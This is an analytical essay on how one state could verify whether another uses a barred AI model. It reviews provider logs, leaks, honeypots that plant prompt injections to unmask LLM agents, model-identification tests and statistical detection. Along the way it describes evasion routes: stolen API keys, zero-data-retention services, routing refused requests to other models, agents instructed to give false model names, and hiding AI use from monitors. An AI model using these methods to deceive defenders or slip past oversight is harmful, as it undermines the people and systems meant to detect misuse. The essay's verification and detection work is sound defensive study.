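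Neither attacker was unusually careless. Cisco's security research arm, Talos, gathered a large collection of such records that many attackers had accidentally exposed online from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Even partial records were informative. For one attacker, Talos had no conversations, only the standing instructions he had written for his agent, the tools it built and their output. His working notes were in French, and a settings file listed 121 types of command that the agent could run without asking for approval. In another case, Talos recovered manipulative political emails that an AI had drafted to promote a game, but found no proof that anyone had sent them. Between A and B, a draft like this would be enough to show a breach if a barred model wrote it, because the pledge covers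 planning as well as action.

A's intelligence service could try to get such files by breaking into B's computers. But if A showed them to anyone, B would say that A had written them, since a session log is mostly text. A's best answer would be a matching record from the company that ran the model, showing the same requests at the same times. Google already makes a similar comparison between its logs of Gemini use and evidence from real attacks. If B ran the model itself, only B would have a matching record.

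### Defectors, leaks and the press

Insiders can reveal activity that no outside company has logged. Ken Alibek, who became second-in-command of the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat, defected to the United States in 1992, after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist, and described how the programme worked. He said that most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science, and learned otherwise only if they were promoted into an inner circle. His defection came far too late by Nitze's standard, although the possibility of an earlier one might have worried the programme's managers.

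B's secret would be easier to keep than Biopreparat's in some ways, because Biopreparat needed laboratories full of people, while AI can reduce the number of staff who might talk. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese unit that monitors religious groups. A single office with an AI assistant now does work that once took the unit many teams of analysts, and it produces thousands of investigations a month. But offices that routinely use AI tend to write down how they use it. A local state security bureau in China had Claude turn its daily routine into a manual for colleagues, including a prompt telling the model to act as an intelligence analyst. A would learn much more from a leaked copy of such a manual than from rumours.

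An insider may also be honestly wrong about which model is in use. The same report accuses two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers as their own models' work. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a person and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. The customer believed that the answer came from Moonshot's model, Kimi. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* covers the disclosure. B's officers could likewise break the pledge without knowing it if a supplier switched their requests to a barred model. A defector from that office would then sincerely name the wrong model, as would officers speaking on an intercepted phone call.

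The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command was using Claude during the strikes on Iran. This is the closest real case to a government being caught using a model it had renounced. It was easy to expose because the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was public and the two were quarrelling openly. Reporters would have much less information about a secret programme in a country without a free press.

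Leaks are more convincing when they agree with another source. In 2023 the journalists' network Forbidden Stories found a sales brochure for a surveillance product from the company S2T among leaked Colombian military files. Three years later Anthropic banned an account that was building a system with closely matching features, apparently for the same company. The brochure and the account data came from unrelated sources, so a forger would have had to fake both.

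### What the logs miss

Provider logs only record the use of models that the provider runs. Anyone can download an *open-weight model* and run it privately, which leaves no record with its maker or any other outsider. The same is true when a government trains and runs its own model. A provider's logs also don't show how a system is used after a commercial model has helped design it, if the system itself runs elsewhere. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on a local model, so the surveillance could continue after Anthropic banned the consultant's account.

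Where logs do exist, they may identify the wrong user. Programs connect to a commercial model with an API key, a kind of password that also determines who gets the bill. One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen keys, switching between keys so that his requests blended in with those of their owners. If B's hackers attacked A's power grid using keys stolen from a hospital in A, the logs would record their requests as the hospital's.

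Users can also spread a job across several AI companies so that none of them sees the whole. Anthropic found a platform for virologists that used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. The platform also reached Claude through a service with *zero data retention*, which means that the content of requests is not stored and there may be no conversation to look up later.

### Why B should believe a company based in A

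If an AI company in A announces that B's cyber command has used a barred model, B's government has obvious reasons to doubt it, because the company pays taxes in A, may sell to A's army and wants favorable treatment from A's regulators. In its September report, Anthropic said it had searched a month of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions", a category that only makes sense from Washington's point of view. The report's cases include operations that Anthropic ties to China, Russia, Iran, Mali and the United Arab Emirates, but none that it ties to the American government.

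Anthropic does not only accuse Washington's rivals, since the Emirates are an American partner. Publishing indicators that others can test also helps to address concerns about bias. But even an unbiased company would tend to expose B more than A. Anthropic investigates B's spies because their use of Claude breaks its rules, whereas A's forces are customers with a contract, and much of their use may be classified. The company could therefore have conclusive evidence that A had broken the pledge and be forbidden to tell B.

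B would have more reason to accept the logs if both sides had to provide them. A and B could each require their AI companies to preserve the records of any account that the other side challenges, and to let inspectors from a neutral state read them. The companies could deposit daily hashes of their logs with that state, so that nobody could rewrite the records after an accusation without being detected. The inspectors would learn a good deal about both sides' secrets, and both armies would probably object. The scheme also assumes that the logs were accurate when the companies deposited the hashes.

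### Whether the view will get worse

The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes provider logs as defenders' clearest source of information about hackers' use of AI, but predicts that the logs will become less useful. It argues that attackers will probably leave commercial models if privately run models become about as cost-effective, if safeguards on commercial models become too strict, or if most attacks stop needing the best models.

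The last may already have happened for ordinary crime. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the Addis Ababa attacker could easily have got the same level of automation from Qwen 3.6, which he could have run on his own hardware. He would then have left no logs with Anthropic or OpenAI.

The evidence is mixed on whether safeguards push users towards models that no company logs. Talos saw one attacker give up on a model with restrictions and finish the work on an uncensored one. But when the Chinese AI company Zhipu found the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model too obstructive, its staff moved to an older Claude model and to a rival American company's best one, according to Anthropic. Their use was therefore still logged. Demand for the most advanced commercial models also remains strong. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI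 companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased version of Claude.

These examples probably make the position look better than it is, because companies can only report on the users who stayed. Hackers who switched to private models last year don't appear in the 832 accounts or in any of Anthropic's case studies. The essay's forecast could be coming true without any sign of it in the logs.

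Captured files should be more useful when a faction runs a private model, because its agents still need instructions and often keep notes between sessions so that they can resume their work. Attackers are storing more of their methods in such files, which gives investigators more to find. According to the essay, however, AI is expected to get better at hiding traces of its activity, and nearly all the captures so far depended on somebody's mistake. A general staff that keeps its model on a sealed network and wipes the machines every night would make fewer such mistakes.

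The forecast matters less to A and B than to companies defending themselves against criminals, because each government can run its own suspect model, and A never had outside logs of B's model to lose. A's companies could still use their logs to catch B using a foreign model, or to catch contractors and gangs who work for B and have only commercial accounts. If B's officers use B's model in B's own building, A needs a defector, a leak or a stolen file to find out.

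## Traces that AI leaves in cyber operations

If B's hackers break into A's power grid, A's engineers can study the commands the intruders ran, when they ran them and any programs they left behind, without waiting for a defector or for an AI company to open its logs. A wants to learn whether AI took part, which model was used and who directed it, and each answer needs different evidence.

### A decoy that tests for language models

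A *honeypot* is a decoy computer that defenders set up to attract intruders and study them. It has no legitimate users, so every visitor is worth investigating. In the Palisade Research study *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) adapted a honeypot to identify intruders driven by a language model.

The researchers set up a deliberately vulnerable server that accepted remote logins and put it online at ten internet addresses in various countries. To make it look valuable, they gave it domain names that suggested government defence work. They then planted messages where an intruder would see them, in the login greeting, the output of common commands and some of the files. These messages were *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in text to influence a model that reads it. They have no effect on an ordinary attack script, which can't interpret English, but a model may follow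 them. If an intruder complied, another message asked it to reveal its original instructions.

A curious person might also obey a planted message, so Reworr and Volkov timed the replies too. In their laboratory, hacking agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o gave 173 responses, taking 1.2 seconds on average and typically no more than 1.7 seconds, even when answering a planted message. People need several seconds to read a message, think and type, so the researchers set the cutoff at 1.7 seconds. The ordinary scripts that attacked the decoy were even faster, averaging about 0.7 seconds, so a fast reply was a sign of a language model only if it also showed that the attacker had understood the message.

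In about three months, the decoy recorded 8,130,731 attempts and 8 possible AI agents. At least one of the eight was probably human. It followed a planted instruction, but its commands came about six seconds apart on average, with many gaps of more than ten seconds. Another followed the planted instruction and passed the speed test, but its median reply time of 1.72 seconds was very close to the cutoff.

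### What the count can and cannot show

Eight in 8.1 million is about one in a million, but that is the share of attempts rather than attackers, and a single script can try thousands of passwords in an afternoon. The trial would also have missed any agent that ignored the planted messages. Reworr and Volkov note that their decoys covered a small part of the internet and that attackers who target states may use more sophisticated methods. B's cyber command would have little reason to visit a random server with a weak password.

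The count is also old, since it covers the months before January 2025. By November 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a shift among attackers from simple prompting to teams of autonomous agents. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), a report for the cloud security company Wiz, counted twenty newly disclosed incidents in about three weeks that it connected to this trend. Nobody knows how many attacks these incidents were drawn from, so they don't give a new rate to compare with one in a million. But given these reports, A can't safely assume that an intruder is probably not using AI.

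The method has also aged. A response-time threshold set for GPT-4o may not fit models that reason at length before each command, which could look as slow as people. Planted messages also work less well than they used to. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tested a widely published injection that asks an agent which model it is. They tried it on agents running five recent models. In 30 runs, no agent gave its true name, and every agent recognised the message as an injection. In 12 of the 21 runs that the researchers could judge fairly, the agent went on to call the machine a honeypot or a trap.

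Those agents still replied to the message 27 times, with blank forms, placeholders or the false name suggested in one version of the message. An ordinary script would have sent nothing. A planted message may therefore still reveal a language model's presence, while also alerting the attacker that somebody is looking for one.

### Speed, several routes at once, and labels

A's engineers can also look for AI in the way an intruder works. In October 2026 Microsoft blamed an attack through the software company ConnectWise on a group it calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state. The group used ARTEX, an open-source hacking program in which one AI agent plans the attack and others run the tools. It reached cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations, making 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute (Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned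 threat group*). Most of its attempts failed, but in several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*).

The sign-in rate is the least informative of these figures, since a simple password-guessing script could match it. The agent's preparation is better evidence. IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026) reports that the agent downloaded a site's code, configuration files and technical documentation within minutes of first contact. It studied each target first, whereas a simple script works through a fixed list. A skilled person could do the same at one company, but doing it at hundreds would take a large staff. According to Burke's *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (2026), Microsoft also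 pointed out that agents work through weekends and holidays and try several ways in at once.

Some agents give the things they create names that help identify them. McCarthy and Ramati found attackers' agents putting words such as "pentest" and "recon" into the names of accounts and other things they created, along with a task number that kept rising. The numbers helped McCarthy and Ramati link intrusions at more than a dozen organisations to one operator, with varying confidence. IP addresses would have been little use, because the operator used more than 220 against a single target.

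A would also have to rule out its own staff as the source. Sophos, a security company, examined alarms from its customers' Windows computers and found that ordinary AI agents were setting them off. An agent can look like an intruder when it writes code, installs software and tries another approach after something fails. If A's engineers use agents to maintain the grid, some of the machine-like activity on its network will come from those agents. Harmless activity is less common on a decoy, although an agent in a misconfigured test could still get in by accident, as Claude did in the incidents that Anthropic studied.

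### Whether models take bait more often than people

Defenders can also plant bait, such as a file called passwords.txt or a fake access key, and watch who touches it. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai on research by Prinos, Brush and Denton, compares how often models and people fall for such bait. The researchers showed 21 models the kind of material a hacker sees when scouting a target, such as file listings and web server replies, with real weaknesses and bait mixed in. The models went for the bait 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human security testers. When models identified a trap as such in their written reasoning, they still attacked it 73% of the time.

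This study comes from a vendor and advises customers to plant bait everywhere. The models answered 174 set questions rather than attacking live systems, and the human figures came from an earlier experiment by other researchers. Even if the result is accurate, taking the bait is weak evidence of AI, because models were only about twice as likely as people to take it. The behaviour also seems to depend on instructions. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attacking agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 19% of the time by default, but 97% of the time once its instructions listed specific clues.

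Decoys are much better at revealing a break-in than at revealing whether the intruder is using AI. Tracebit, which sells decoys, reports in *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* that it ran ARTEX 59 times in Amazon's cloud and that every run touched a decoy, most within five minutes. A could use decoys to detect an intrusion early and then look for other signs of AI in what the intruder does next.

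### Clues in the code

Attackers sometimes leave programs behind, and these may be the only trace of the work they did before the intrusion began. Guru and colleagues found that most of the AI's help came at this stage.

In May 2026 Google's threat analysts reported that a criminal group had a program for exploiting a flaw in a popular tool for administering computers over the web. The flaw was a *zero-day*, meaning the tool's makers did not yet know about it, and it let an attacker with a valid password skip the second login check. Notebookcheck reports that Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had written the program. TechRepublic's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Build Zero-Day Exploit* mentions two of the clues, textbook formatting and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. The code was also full of comments explaining it as if to a student.

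The tidy formatting and the comments are each weak clues, because many people write code that way. The severity score is stranger, because such scores normally accompany public reports of flaws, and criminals keeping this flaw secret had little reason to invent a score. Together, the clues are good evidence that a model wrote the program, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code.

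Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) reports that Google could not identify the model used, though it did not believe it was its own model, Gemini. If A found a similar program in its power grid, it could be fairly sure that B's hackers had used AI, but B could answer that the model was a trusted one, and A would be unable to refute this. Code of this kind will also become weaker evidence as more programmers, honest and otherwise, have AI write their software.

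A program that consults a model while it runs leaves more evidence. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described LAMEHUG, malware that attackers had emailed to Ukrainian officials. It sent written requests over the internet to a Qwen model, which wrote the commands that the malware then ran to search the infected computer and copy documents. An investigator with a copy of such malware can see which model it calls, and the victim's network records may show the requests. If the program found in A's grid called a barred model, A would have strong evidence that the attackers had used that model. The evidence would not be quite conclusive, because the service receiving the requests might secretly pass them to another model, as Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of doing. CERT-UA still had to identify the attackers by other means, and it linked LAMEHUG to the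 Russian group APT28 with only moderate confidence.

### Identifying the model from what it does

Most intruders don't leave a file that names their AI model. Pasquini and colleagues tried to identify the model using only the requests and commands that reach the target. They built decoy services that offered something an attacker would want in exchange for information, rather than planting instructions.

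One decoy appeared to hold the keys and passwords for software at electricity substations. To get them, an agent first had to name the model it was running, which the decoy presented as a technical formality before opening a connection. The agent then had to write several short texts, such as a log entry and a note on how to undo a change. The researchers had agents built on 15 models attack this decoy and a second that worked similarly. In a small side test, the request for a name drew a true answer in 14 of 15 runs, whereas the planted message had drawn none.

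In 32% of runs in the main trial, the agent gave at least one false model name, usually that of a retired model. On the substation decoy, 13 of the 15 models gave the name of a retired version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least once. One agent running Grok 4.6 gave 69 different names, only one of which was correct. An investigator who believed every name would repeatedly accuse the wrong model. The researchers therefore accepted the first properly written name that wasn't on a list of known false ones. This rule identified the correct model in 88% of runs on one decoy and 90% on the other.

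When an agent gave no usable name, software compared its writing with samples from known models and chose the closest match. The software breaks text into fragments of two to five characters and measures how often each occurs, giving more weight to the rarer ones. Writing alone identified the correct model 45% of the time on one decoy and 54% on the other, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Using names and writing together raised accuracy to 90 to 92%, which barely changed when the agents had a task that was missing from the samples.

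It also held up when the agents ran in an unfamiliar *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools. Harnesses leave traces too. Some, for example, shorten a password before the model sees it, so an intruder who tries to log in with the shortened version reveals which harness it is using. Tests like this identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. That could help A connect one intrusion with another, but the pledge is about the model, and many harnesses can run many different models. Finding ARTEX, for example, shows that AI took part but not which model was used.

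Reported accuracy is higher on easier problems. Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier system, Trace, that identified the correct model family in 98% of sessions from the commands agents typed. It had to distinguish between only seven models, each from a different family, in a single attack scenario.

### Where identification fails

The 90% figure depends on agents not trying to hide which model they are. When the researchers told six models to give a particular false name, the models did so in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of the combined method fell from 95% to 8%. Accuracy from writing alone fell only from 81% to 77%. (Both starting figures are higher than in the main trial, probably because this test used fewer models and one task.) The researchers then changed the combined method to ignore any name for which they had no writing samples, which brought its accuracy back to 79%. This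 worked because the false names belonged to models outside their collection, so a false name from inside it would presumably still have defeated the method.

A's larger problem is that it may have no sample of B's model. The writing test always picks the closest match among the models it covers, so it would misidentify any other model as one of them. B may run the suspect model only in its own buildings, in which case A could collect samples only by stealing a copy or catching the model in an earlier attack. An agent may reveal the name of a model that nobody expected. When the researchers put a few traps on the open internet, one trap identified DeepSeek-V4.1, which was not among their 15 models. But B's cyber command would be unwise to rely on a model that reveals its name.

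Closely related models are also hard to tell apart. The writing test recognised GLM-5.3 in only 21% of runs, and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash sometimes identified itself as GLM-5.3. If the pledge bars one version of a model and allows the next, as it might with Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, an accuser would have to show which of the two was used. The pledge would be easier to enforce if it barred or allowed closely related models together.

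The trial also covered few of the strongest commercial models, because most refused to carry out the attacks. It included Claude Opus 5 through a programme for approved security researchers. Nobody knows how well the method would work on the strongest models, or on a government's version with the refusals removed.

### Who sent it

Even if A establishes that a barred model attacked its grid, it still has to connect the attack to B, and widely shared tools make that harder. A Chinese developer published ARTEX in July 2026, and attackers were using it against South Korean banks by late September. By the time the developer closed the code on October 8, other people had made more than 12,000 copies, according to IntelFusions. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused it. Microsoft's naming system links two of them, Salt Typhoon and Crystal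 Typhoon, to China and another two, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, to North Korea. McCarthy and Ramati warn against treating ARTEX attacks as one campaign or blaming them on one actor. A could therefore learn very little about who was using the tool from its Chinese origin.

The skill shown in an attack no longer helps identify the attacker either, as Anthropic concluded. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports a similar warning from Google. According to CyberInsider, one criminal that Google tracked used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours. If A's analysts reasoned that only a state could have broken into the grid so quickly, they might blame B for a gang's attack.

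A group's habits are a better guide to who is responsible. According to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026), Storm-0940, which Microsoft says has been active since 2021, usually guessed passwords, added its own credentials to cloud applications that the victim already trusted, and then copied the mail. With ARTEX it did much the same, only faster. So a group that adopts AI may remain recognisable, at least while its long-time members still choose the methods. But a newcomer with an agent has no history to recognise, and someone could tell a model to copy a known group's methods from public reports. Such imitation is part of the wider problem of planted evidence.

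Attackers' carelessness may help A more than any of these signs. ARTEX came with a control panel that anyone on the internet could reach unless the operator locked it down, and many never did. *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 exposed panels, most of which first appeared after the code was no longer on GitHub. In one case, McCarthy and Ramati could study both sides of an attack because the operator's logs had leaked. If A found the panel behind the attack on its grid, it might learn from it which model was used, what orders the model was given and perhaps who the operator was. Otherwise, A would need to combine its own records with intelligence about B, such as an intercepted order or a payment to the gang that carried out the attack.

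### When A finds no traces

If A searches its networks and finds no sign of AI, it still can't conclude that B is keeping the pledge. Attackers can remove or disguise every sign described here, and the known cases come disproportionately from attackers who didn't bother. McCarthy and Ramati call the attacks they studied "far from stealthy". An intelligence service that had promised not to use a model would take more trouble to hide its use than a criminal who had made no such promise.

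B could also keep the model off A's network. Its hackers could have the model find the weakness and write the tools, then carry out the intrusion by hand. A would see human typing speeds and mistakes, and perhaps some slightly odd code.

The traps can still slow a cheat down. An agent that works slowly enough to pass for a person, or has a person type its commands, loses much of the speed that made it attractive. If A's decoys make B use its model that cautiously, B could still get into the grid, but it would probably reach fewer targets before A noticed.

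## Signs of AI help in analysis, strategy and persuasion

Suppose B moves two divisions to its northern border, and its foreign ministry issues a statement that turns one of A's allies against the war. Both actions work well for B, and A's analysts suspect that the barred model suggested them. A can see only the troop movement and the statement. There was no network intrusion this time, so A has no commands to time and no programs to examine.

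Covert AI help is hardest to detect in strategic work. A war involves few major strategic decisions, and A doesn't know what B's officers would have decided without help. An officer can also rewrite the model's advice before anyone outside B sees it.

Chess officials have the most experience with this problem, because a player who cheats may leave no evidence except the moves.

### How chess officials infer help from a machine

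A chess *engine* is a program that finds good moves, and the best engines are stronger than the world champion. A player who secretly consults one will tend to play the moves it ranks highest. Honest players often choose the same moves, so officials need to know how often an honest player of the same strength would do so.

FIDE, the international chess federation, uses a method that the computer scientist Kenneth Regan developed. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) gives the rates at which players are expected to agree with a chess engine. A player rated 1400, a modest club standard, picks the engine's first choice on about 39% of moves, and a player rated 2800, the level of the world's best, does so on about 61%. The range is narrow partly because many positions have one obvious move.

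Regan's full test therefore works position by position. For each one, a statistical model estimates the probability *r* that a player of that rating would pick the engine's first choice. Adding up these probabilities gives the number of matches to expect from honest play. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, write the last step as:

z = (observed matches − Σr) / √(Σ r(1 − r))

The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of the variation due to chance, so z measures the excess agreement in standard deviations. For example, if a player faces 100 positions and *r* is 0.5 in each, the expected number of matches is 50 and the standard deviation is 5. A player with 65 matches has a z of 3, which an honest player would reach about once in 750 tries.

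Regan regards 2.5 as the lowest z that strongly supports other evidence, such as a hidden phone, and 5 as the level at which officials might judge on statistics alone. He sets the bar high because FIDE events produce nearly 100,000 individual results a year, so rare scores are bound to occur by chance. In 2023 his quick screening test, which uses broad averages instead of the particular positions, gave one player a score five standard deviations above normal. The player was rated in the 1400s and had scored only four points out of nine. The full test often brings a suspicious score back to normal because it accounts for positions where the best moves were unusually obvious. Regan says officials must also consider how common cheating is in that kind of event.

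Even when a method is this well developed, both sides in a dispute can claim that it supports them. In 2022 the world chess champion, Magnus Carlsen, accused the American grandmaster Hans Niemann of cheating. Time reports that Chess.com cited Regan to support some of its own allegations against Niemann, who then sued for $100 million and cited Regan's analysis too.

### A little help at the right moment

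Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, measured how much a chess player gains from very limited cheating. Two copies of an engine, set to the strength of an ordinary club player, played each other while a far stronger engine occasionally advised White. Without advice, White averaged 0.51 points a game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. Advice on one randomly chosen move raised the average only to 0.512. When the stronger engine chose when to advise, advice on one move raised the average to 0.71, and advice on two moves raised it to 0.82.

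Help this sparse takes many games to detect statistically. Suppose officials count 40 moves a game, and an honest player would match the engine on about 20 of them. A cheat who plays one engine move a game that they would never have found alone adds one match a game, and that excess takes about ninety games to reach three standard deviations.

Turk and Polson also point out that z depends only on the total number of matches. A cheat can consult the engine in the hardest positions, play slightly worse in the easy ones, and end up with an honest player's total. Their proposed test looks for accuracy rising just after a position becomes difficult. In simulations of 60-game matches, it caught 98% of players who took heavy help, 46% of those who took moderate help, and almost none of those who took subtle help.

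B's officers could likewise save the barred model for the one or two decisions that matter most. However, Keren's helper could pick the right moment only because it watched the whole game. If B wants the model to identify the crucial decision, it has to keep the model updated throughout the war, which gives A much more use to discover. If the officers choose the moment themselves, they may use the model on a decision that changes little.

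### How many decisions A would need

A can apply the same arithmetic to war planning. Suppose A has a copy of the barred model and can prompt it to choose among B's options. Suppose also that planners without AI pick the same option as the model 50% of the time, while planners who use the model do so 60% of the time. Over *n* independent decisions, the unaided planners' rate of agreement with the model has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, so the ten-point difference is 0.1 ÷ (0.5/√n), or 0.2√n standard deviations.

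On average, A needs 225 decisions to reach three standard deviations and 625 to reach Regan's level for judging on statistics alone. Ten decisions give only about 0.6 standard deviations. A would typically see B's planners agree with the model six times out of ten, and a fair coin lands heads at least that often in 38% of ten-flip trials. Even with 225 decisions, luck would leave a cheating B below three standard deviations about half the time.

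A needs fewer decisions to detect the model's use if B almost always follows its advice. If aided planners agreed with the model 90% of the time, about 15 decisions would be enough. A might therefore catch a government that let the model set its strategy, but miss one whose officers used it as one adviser among several.

### Why wartime decisions fit the chess model poorly

The 50% in this example is an assumption, and A would have no good way to measure the real figure. Regan can calculate what to expect from a player because he has data from hundreds of thousands of games, but nobody has a comparable record of generals choosing between the same options.

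The closest study is *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), which compared six AI models with groups of students who had played states and organisations in four crisis simulations. The models received the same briefings as the students and chose actions from the same fixed menus. In the first round, they chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time, depending on the model. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Agreement also varied by subject, from highest for a wildfire to lowest for a confrontation in the Arctic. The baseline rate of agreement thus varied by much more than the ten points that A hopes to detect.

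More data would not correct a wrong baseline. If B's honest planners agree with the model 60% of the time and A assumes 50%, B's agreement rate will be about three standard deviations above A's baseline after 225 decisions and about five after 625, even though B is innocent.

Decisions also accumulate slowly. The four simulations together produced only 63 in the first round and 45 in the second. Even if all 108 had been independent, with a baseline of exactly 50%, a ten-point difference would have been only about two standard deviations. Real decisions in a war are far from independent. Once B commits to an attack in the north, its choices about bridges, fuel and air cover largely follow from that, so A might count 225 decisions when B had made only twenty independent ones.

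A chess official can also give an engine the exact position that the player saw. But A would have to guess what B's officers knew, what they asked the model and which options they considered. It would then have to decide whether an attack at dawn by two divisions counts as the same choice as the attack at night by three that A's own copy of the model recommends. Turk and Polson's test would be even harder to apply, because it needs a score for the quality of each move, and historians still disagree about how good decisions were in wars that ended a century ago.

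Finally, the pledge lets B use AI that the evaluators trust, so A must be able to tell a barred model from a permitted one. Solopova and colleagues measured how far the six models agreed with one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The models scored 0.41, and adding the students lowered the score only to 0.39. If the students' choices hardly stand out from the models', A is unlikely to distinguish one model from another by its choices.

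### Whether one text came from a model

A document gives A more to examine than a decision does, since a few pages contain thousands of choices of words. But Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on how well any detector can do:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a standard score for detectors. It is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen AI text as more suspicious than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how different the two kinds of text are. It is the largest difference, across all properties a text could have, between the share of AI texts and the share of human texts with that property. It is 0 if the two kinds are statistically identical and 1 if they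 never overlap.

If TV is 0.1, the bound is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, only slightly better than guessing. A detector's verdict depends only on the text, so no detector can flag AI texts more than ten percentage points more often than human ones. If A accepts wrongly flagging 5% of human documents, it will catch at most 15% of the AI documents. The formula comes from averaging this maximum catch rate over every possible rate of wrong flags. The bound is much looser when the two kinds of text differ more, rising to 0.875 at a TV of 0.5.

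Nobody knows the total variation distance (TV) between human-written and AI-written versions of faction B's staff papers. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated that TV fell as language models improved, and they note that people can evade detection by using a model to imitate human writing. An officer who rewrites the model's draft would presumably reduce TV further. A developer can raise TV by adding a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, but B has no reason to watermark a model it uses secretly.

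Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the limit can be less discouraging if the detector sees many texts from the same source. As long as AI and human texts differ at all, the distance between a collection of AI texts and a collection of human texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. The best detector compares how likely each source was to produce the whole collection.

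The planning example illustrates both results. The TV between planners who pick the model's option 60% of the time and planners who pick it 50% of the time is exactly 0.1, so no detector can score above 0.595 on one decision. A detector that counts matches over 225 independent decisions scores about 0.98. The two papers are consistent, and in practice detection depends on how many samples A can get.

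The reply also assumes that everything in the collection has the same origin. If B's staff write nine papers out of ten themselves and take only the tenth from the model, a ten-point difference shrinks to one point. A would then need 22,500 papers instead of 225 to reach three standard deviations. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reports that Chakraborty and colleagues also derived a version of their result for texts that depend on one another. That version matters for B's papers because successive drafts of one plan repeat much of the same wording, but neither version helps A with a single war plan.

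### Estimating AI's share of many documents

A detector that often misjudges single items can still give a good estimate for a large group. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, used this to estimate how much code AI was writing in different countries.

One study trained a detector on Python functions, short pieces of a program that each do one job. Most of the human examples dated from 2018, before capable coding models existed. To get comparable AI examples, the researchers had one model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. The detector scored an AUROC of 0.964 on functions outside its training data.

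They then corrected for its mistakes. If the detector flags a share *d* of all functions, catches a share *t* of those that AI wrote and wrongly flags a share *f* of those that people wrote, then:

AI's true share = (d − f) / (t − f)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector flags 80% of AI-written functions and 10% of human-written ones. If it flags 310 functions in a batch of 1,000, the formula estimates the AI-written share as (0.31 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 30%, which is about 300 functions. This estimate can be accurate even though about 70 of the flagged functions are human work and nobody can say which, because the formula corrects the total for known error rates. It can't show whether a particular flag is wrong, so an official accused because of one flagged document may have written it without AI.

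By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States, 24% in France, 23% in Germany, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. These figures are from *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, the Complexity Science Hub's summary of the published version of the study, and are now badly out of date. They cover only open-source code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, and Daniotti and colleagues warn that the Chinese figure may be distorted because many programmers in China use a rival site.

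This method suits persuasion better than planning because B's propaganda office may publish thousands of posts a month, which A can compare with posts from before capable models existed. A can also look for sudden changes. Daniotti and colleagues saw AI's share of American code jump after the releases of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and ChatGPT. A similar jump in AI's share of the foreign ministry's writing would suggest that B's ministry had adopted a new tool. Domestic parties could check each other's campaign emails the same way.

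The estimate is accurate only if the assumed error rates are. People who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it, which could make the detector flag more human documents. If the detector above comes to flag 15% of human documents while A still assumes 10%, A will estimate that AI wrote about 7% of an archive that is entirely human.

A good estimate would still not show that B broke the pledge, because B's propagandists may be using AI that the pledge allows. The most valuable advice on persuasion may also concern a single choice, such as which ally to court, and people could write all the posts that carry it out.

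### Whether models have recognisable strategic habits

A might do better if each model had a distinctive way of playing against an opponent. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) looked for such "strategic fingerprints" in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

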